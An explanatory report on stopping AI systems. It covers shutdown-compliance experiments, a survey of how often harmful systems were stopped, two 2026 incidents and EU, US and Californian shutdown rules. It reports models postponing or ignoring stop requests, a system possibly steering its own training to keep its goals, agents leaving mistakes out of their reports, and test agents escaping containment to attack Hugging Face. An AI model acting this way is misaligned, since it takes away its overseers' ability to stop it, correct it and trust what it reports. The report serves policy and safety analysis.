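Some language models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found low rates of non-compliance in more realistic settings. Across 63,000 tests, seven models received requests to stop partway through recorded tasks. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

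When models didn't comply, they usually continued the task or postponed the stop, which is much milder than disabling a switch. In one test, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a stop request was genuine but postponed stopping because it hadn't submitted its finished work. In some responses, models agreed to stop but selected the command for postponing.

In these tests, the models could check a digital signature showing that the request to stop came from their operator. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32 fake requests hidden in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Signatures might also help models reject fake requests, but the researchers tested fake requests only without signatures.

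A self-updating system might also act to influence its own updates. If an agent could represent that its actions become training data, it might choose actions partly to keep its current goals from changing. This could preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and the operator would then need to restore an earlier version.

### Stops that don't need the system's consent

A stop enforced from outside, such as cutting the server's power or revoking the agent's passwords, doesn't depend on the system's preferences, because the system doesn't have to carry it out. Such a stop is enough for the payment monitor, and for an agent that can't reach the switch, influence the people who control it or continue its work elsewhere.

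People are often the weakest of these protections, because someone has to decide to use the switch. An agent that writes reports for its supervisors can affect that decision by leaving out its mistakes. Conitzer notes that even a system limited to text messages might persuade someone to change the computers it runs on. The bank therefore needs evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, such as server logs and customers' complaints.

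An outside stop also works only where the operator has control. Perez points out that several organisations may each control part of an AI agent's activity, so stopping it in one place can leave it running in another. In the test that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Outside investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so the attack is not evidence that the agents were avoiding shutdown. But an agent that escapes for any reason may end up on machines its operator can't switch off. The bank can reduce this risk by giving its agent passwords that expire within minutes and blocking it from renting servers or starting programs outside the bank's own network.

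## Who may order a stop, and how often AI systems are stopped

Expiring passwords give the bank a way to stop its agent, but whoever uses it still needs permission. An engineer on night duty may be able to disconnect the payment monitor in a second but have to wait for a manager's approval. A financial regulator may have the legal power to order the same stop but no access to the bank's servers. The same person doesn't need both the power to order a stop and the access to carry it out, because the regulator can order the bank to use its own switch.

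Perez splits the problem of stopping a system into four questions. The table gives the answers for an escalator, which is simple to stop, and for the payment monitor.

| Question | Escalator | Payment monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The moving steps | The blocking of payments, the nightly refit or the whole monitor |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone nearby | The engineer on duty, or a manager for a full shutdown |
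| On what evidence? | Someone is trapped | The monitor blocks 50 payments a minute instead of 50 an hour |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | The engineers', and perhaps that of customers and the regulator |

Rules can let many people report a danger but only a few order a stop. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and the workers, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court to intervene, but cannot order a shutdown.

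Passenger alarms on trains work in a similar way. On current British carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. People who can report a danger but not order a stop need to know that someone has received their report.

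Several companies may each control part of an AI agent, which complicates even the question of what people can stop. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If a bank cuts off one of its agent's tools, the program may try another. A bank that rents its model can stop using it, but cannot stop it from running for other customers.

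### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop classification rules, then applied the rules to the other 1,400. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 of those, which left 1,213.

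In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez doesn't count a later apology, patch or lawsuit as a stop. In 2016, a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. This rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its tests after the fatal crash in Tempe also came after the harm, but Perez counts it as a stop.

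Institutions brought about most of the 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

The built-in stop, which is what many people imagine when they hear "kill switch", worked in about one incident in 38.

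Perez then asked whether someone could have stopped the other 972 systems. A stop was possible in principle in every case. In 340 cases, someone had the means to stop the system but didn't use them. Of the remaining 632, Perez judged that authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

The balance was different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps with little human supervision.

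| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

This definition includes driverless cars. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. The result therefore applies more to machines that failed to detect a hazard in time than to language models with access to email and servers.

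People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Perez found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist a stop. In one, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### How reliable the counts are

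Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. They agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. After correcting for chance agreement, the figures are 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

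Perez settled some of the disagreements between the two models personally and the rest by fixed rules. Where no rule applied, the default was the answer less favourable to Perez's own argument. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five, so two models can make the same mistake.

The finding that most incidents involved no stop holds up well. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically in every respect, 83% had no stop. The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less certain, because it depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez instructed the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases attributed to missing authority. Perez acknowledges that a reader could call many of these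 cases technical, because nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads. Under the extreme assumption that all 331 were technical, authority would be missing in 175 cases and technology in 457.

It is also hard to tell whether the authority to stop a system was missing or just unused. Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which US courts kept using after researchers had documented its racial skew. But Wisconsin's supreme court heard a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using it, with some cautions. The court arguably had the authority to stop the system and chose not to.

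Reporting bias is a separate problem, because a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. Suppose 1,000 AI systems malfunction and built-in switches stop 900 of them before they hurt anyone. Nobody reports those, so only the other 100 enter the database, and institutions stop 20 of them. The database would suggest that 80% of malfunctioning systems kept running and that built-in switches never worked, although 92% of the systems were stopped. The real database also includes an unknown number of near harms, which reduces this bias. Perez's 80% is therefore a share of reported incidents, and the share for all malfunctions could be much lower.

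### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Two stops in the summer of 2026 show that the ability to stop an AI system and the authority to order a stop can lie with different parties. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an order barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone.

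The government cited national security and pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific finding and didn't publish the order. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic completed the staged return to service on 1 July.

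Anthropic could stop the models, but only for everyone at once. There was no agreed legal basis for ordering a stop, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls, which exist to restrict foreign access, not to halt dangerous software. Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how much evidence a stop required and who should judge it. Outsiders still can't tell whether the order was justified, because the government's evidence isn't public.

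The order also showed that the US government can already get a leading model withdrawn without any law on AI shutdowns. Congress therefore has to decide whether to allow such orders and whether to set conditions for them.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 700 agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face. They had coordinated through a shared software repository, which they were meant to read but not change.

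Hugging Face could defend its own servers without anyone's permission and without knowing the source of the intrusion, because the intrusion was enough evidence. This defence protected only Hugging Face, so if the agents had attacked another company next, that company would have had to detect and stop them itself.

OpenAI had authority over the agents, but tracing the intrusion to them took four days. During that time, a regulator with full legal power to order a stop would not have known whom to order. Better logs of the agents' actions, or a way for victims to identify an agent's operator, would have helped more than a new shutdown power.

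### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The main duties for high-risk systems are in four articles:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Build the system so that a human overseer can interrupt it and bring it to a halt in a safe state |
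| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system; if normal use may present a risk, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| 72 | Provider | Keep collecting data on how the system performs after release |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

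The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, to no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in those products. An organisation should check which date now applies to its system.

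The bank's payment monitor probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. An AI system that the bank used to decide who gets a loan would be high-risk, and the bank would have to suspend it if the bank had reason to think that normal use presented a risk.

The bank would struggle to know when it had such a reason. It has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and usually can't inspect the model, so the people who know most about a possible fault often work for the provider.

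Public authorities can order a provider to fix, withdraw or recall an AI system, and a recall can include disabling it, but they have no power to use the stop button that Article 14 requires. They must evaluate the system before ordering any of this, and they can then give the provider up to 15 working days to act. This EU procedure suits a loan system that has been treating applicants unfairly for months, but it is too slow for a fault that spreads in minutes, like Knight Capital's.

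The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven. Only the EU, South Korea and Vietnam had rules aimed at a system in operation, rather than at a service or its availability. South Korea's law comes closest to a public kill switch. The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The law doesn't designate a lead agency, so several could make conflicting requests, or each could wait for another to act.

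### Proposals in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

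The bill might not have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the intrusion began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Legislators could close this gap by covering any test in which a system reaches the outside world.

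In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch, but would let them decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's concern that an open-ended rule could cover ordinary products, such as software that checks drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul's objection blocked unanimous consent, but the bill can still go through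 the normal procedure.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would apply earlier than the others because it covers building a system as well as running one.

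Some form of kill switch has support in both parties. President Trump has said he favours kill switches but has warned against burdensome regulation (Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's plans for AI are still unclear and that states may move faster than Congress.

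### California's recommendations

California may be among those states. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State agencies prepared the recommendations with four outside experts.

California's proposals answer all four of Perez's questions, at least in outline. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Licensed outside organisations would test the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, so the state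 wouldn't have to rely on the developer's account.

An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a backup for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which could let officials order a stop sooner.

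The independence of the outside testers is a weak point. According to CalMatters, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. Under the recommendations, the state could assign auditors itself and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent enough.

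None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

### The case for a public shutdown power

In FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Kennedy argues that companies should control the switch and warns against giving it to any government. Companies understand their systems best and can usually act fastest. But a company that stops its system loses revenue, while much of the harm from letting it run may fall on others.

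Suppose stopping a system would cost its developer $10 million a day in sales, and each day of continued operation carries a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a day, so the developer should stop the system. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected cost is $5 million a day, so continuing is more profitable. Making developers fully liable would in principle remove this incentive, but no company can pay for damage that exceeds what it owns.

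Aviation offers a precedent for stops ordered by public authorities. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after requiring software changes and new pilot training. But public authorities can hesitate too. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European regulators one day before.

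A shutdown power is useful only if somebody notices the problem. FOX 13 Seattle reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates calls a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring of advanced models. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this view, but monitoring also complements shutdown powers by providing the evidence for using them.

### Objections to a public shutdown power

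A government could misuse the power to order a stop, for example to punish a company for political reasons or to help the company's rivals. Nobody outside could check the evidence for the June order, which makes this worry reasonable. Perez proposes that each order give reasons, state what the company must do to resume, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and require a decision within five days, though the company would have to obey in the meantime.

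Judicial review of a stop order can come too late to prevent the damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, but the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Legal safeguards therefore limit misuse but do not rule it out. Giving officials a power to order stops under published conditions still seems safer than leaving them to improvise, as they did in June.

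Shutting down a widely used model would also disrupt hospitals, banks and other organisations that had done nothing wrong. One way to limit this disruption is to match the response to the danger. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu's bill allows the government to slow a system down before shutting it off. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. A bank, for example, would have to keep enough trained staff to authorise urgent payments by hand. This would cost money every year, but it would also protect customers during ordinary failures.

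Officials may also order a stop without understanding what harm the system is preventing. In July 2013 a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. But the engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the handbrakes alone were too weak to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Stopping an AI system can involve the same kind of mistake, so the developer and the main users should work out in advance how to stop it safely.

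Attackers might abuse the power to order a shutdown by forging an order or stealing an official's password. The company can guard against this by confirming each order through a separate channel, such as a call to a known number, before acting on it. This takes a few minutes, which is acceptable for most dangers. The risk would be greater if officials could switch systems off remotely, because an attacker would then have to deceive only one organisation. Some researchers propose processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. Such processors would stop even if nobody noticed a fault, but an attacker who blocked the renewals could disable many systems at once.

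A government can't make people abroad stop running a model they have already downloaded. International cooperation may depend on goodwill, as it did when security companies and internet registries worked together against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. One participant said the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because people would quit.

A stop can still help if it misses some copies of a system. The largest models need specialised hardware, and relatively few companies rent out enough of it to run them. Perez therefore proposes emergency powers to order computing and hosting companies to interrupt a dangerous agent. Such an order wouldn't affect a small model on someone's own computer. No law in Perez's survey provides for these powers.

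The remaining defence against copies that nobody can switch off is to make their actions easier to reverse. Perez suggests delaying the final effect of certain instructions. The bank could hold unusually large transfers for an hour and keep deleted records recoverable for a month. Some honest customers would have to wait for their money, but staff could cancel a fraudulent transfer without knowing which system had ordered it or where that system was running.
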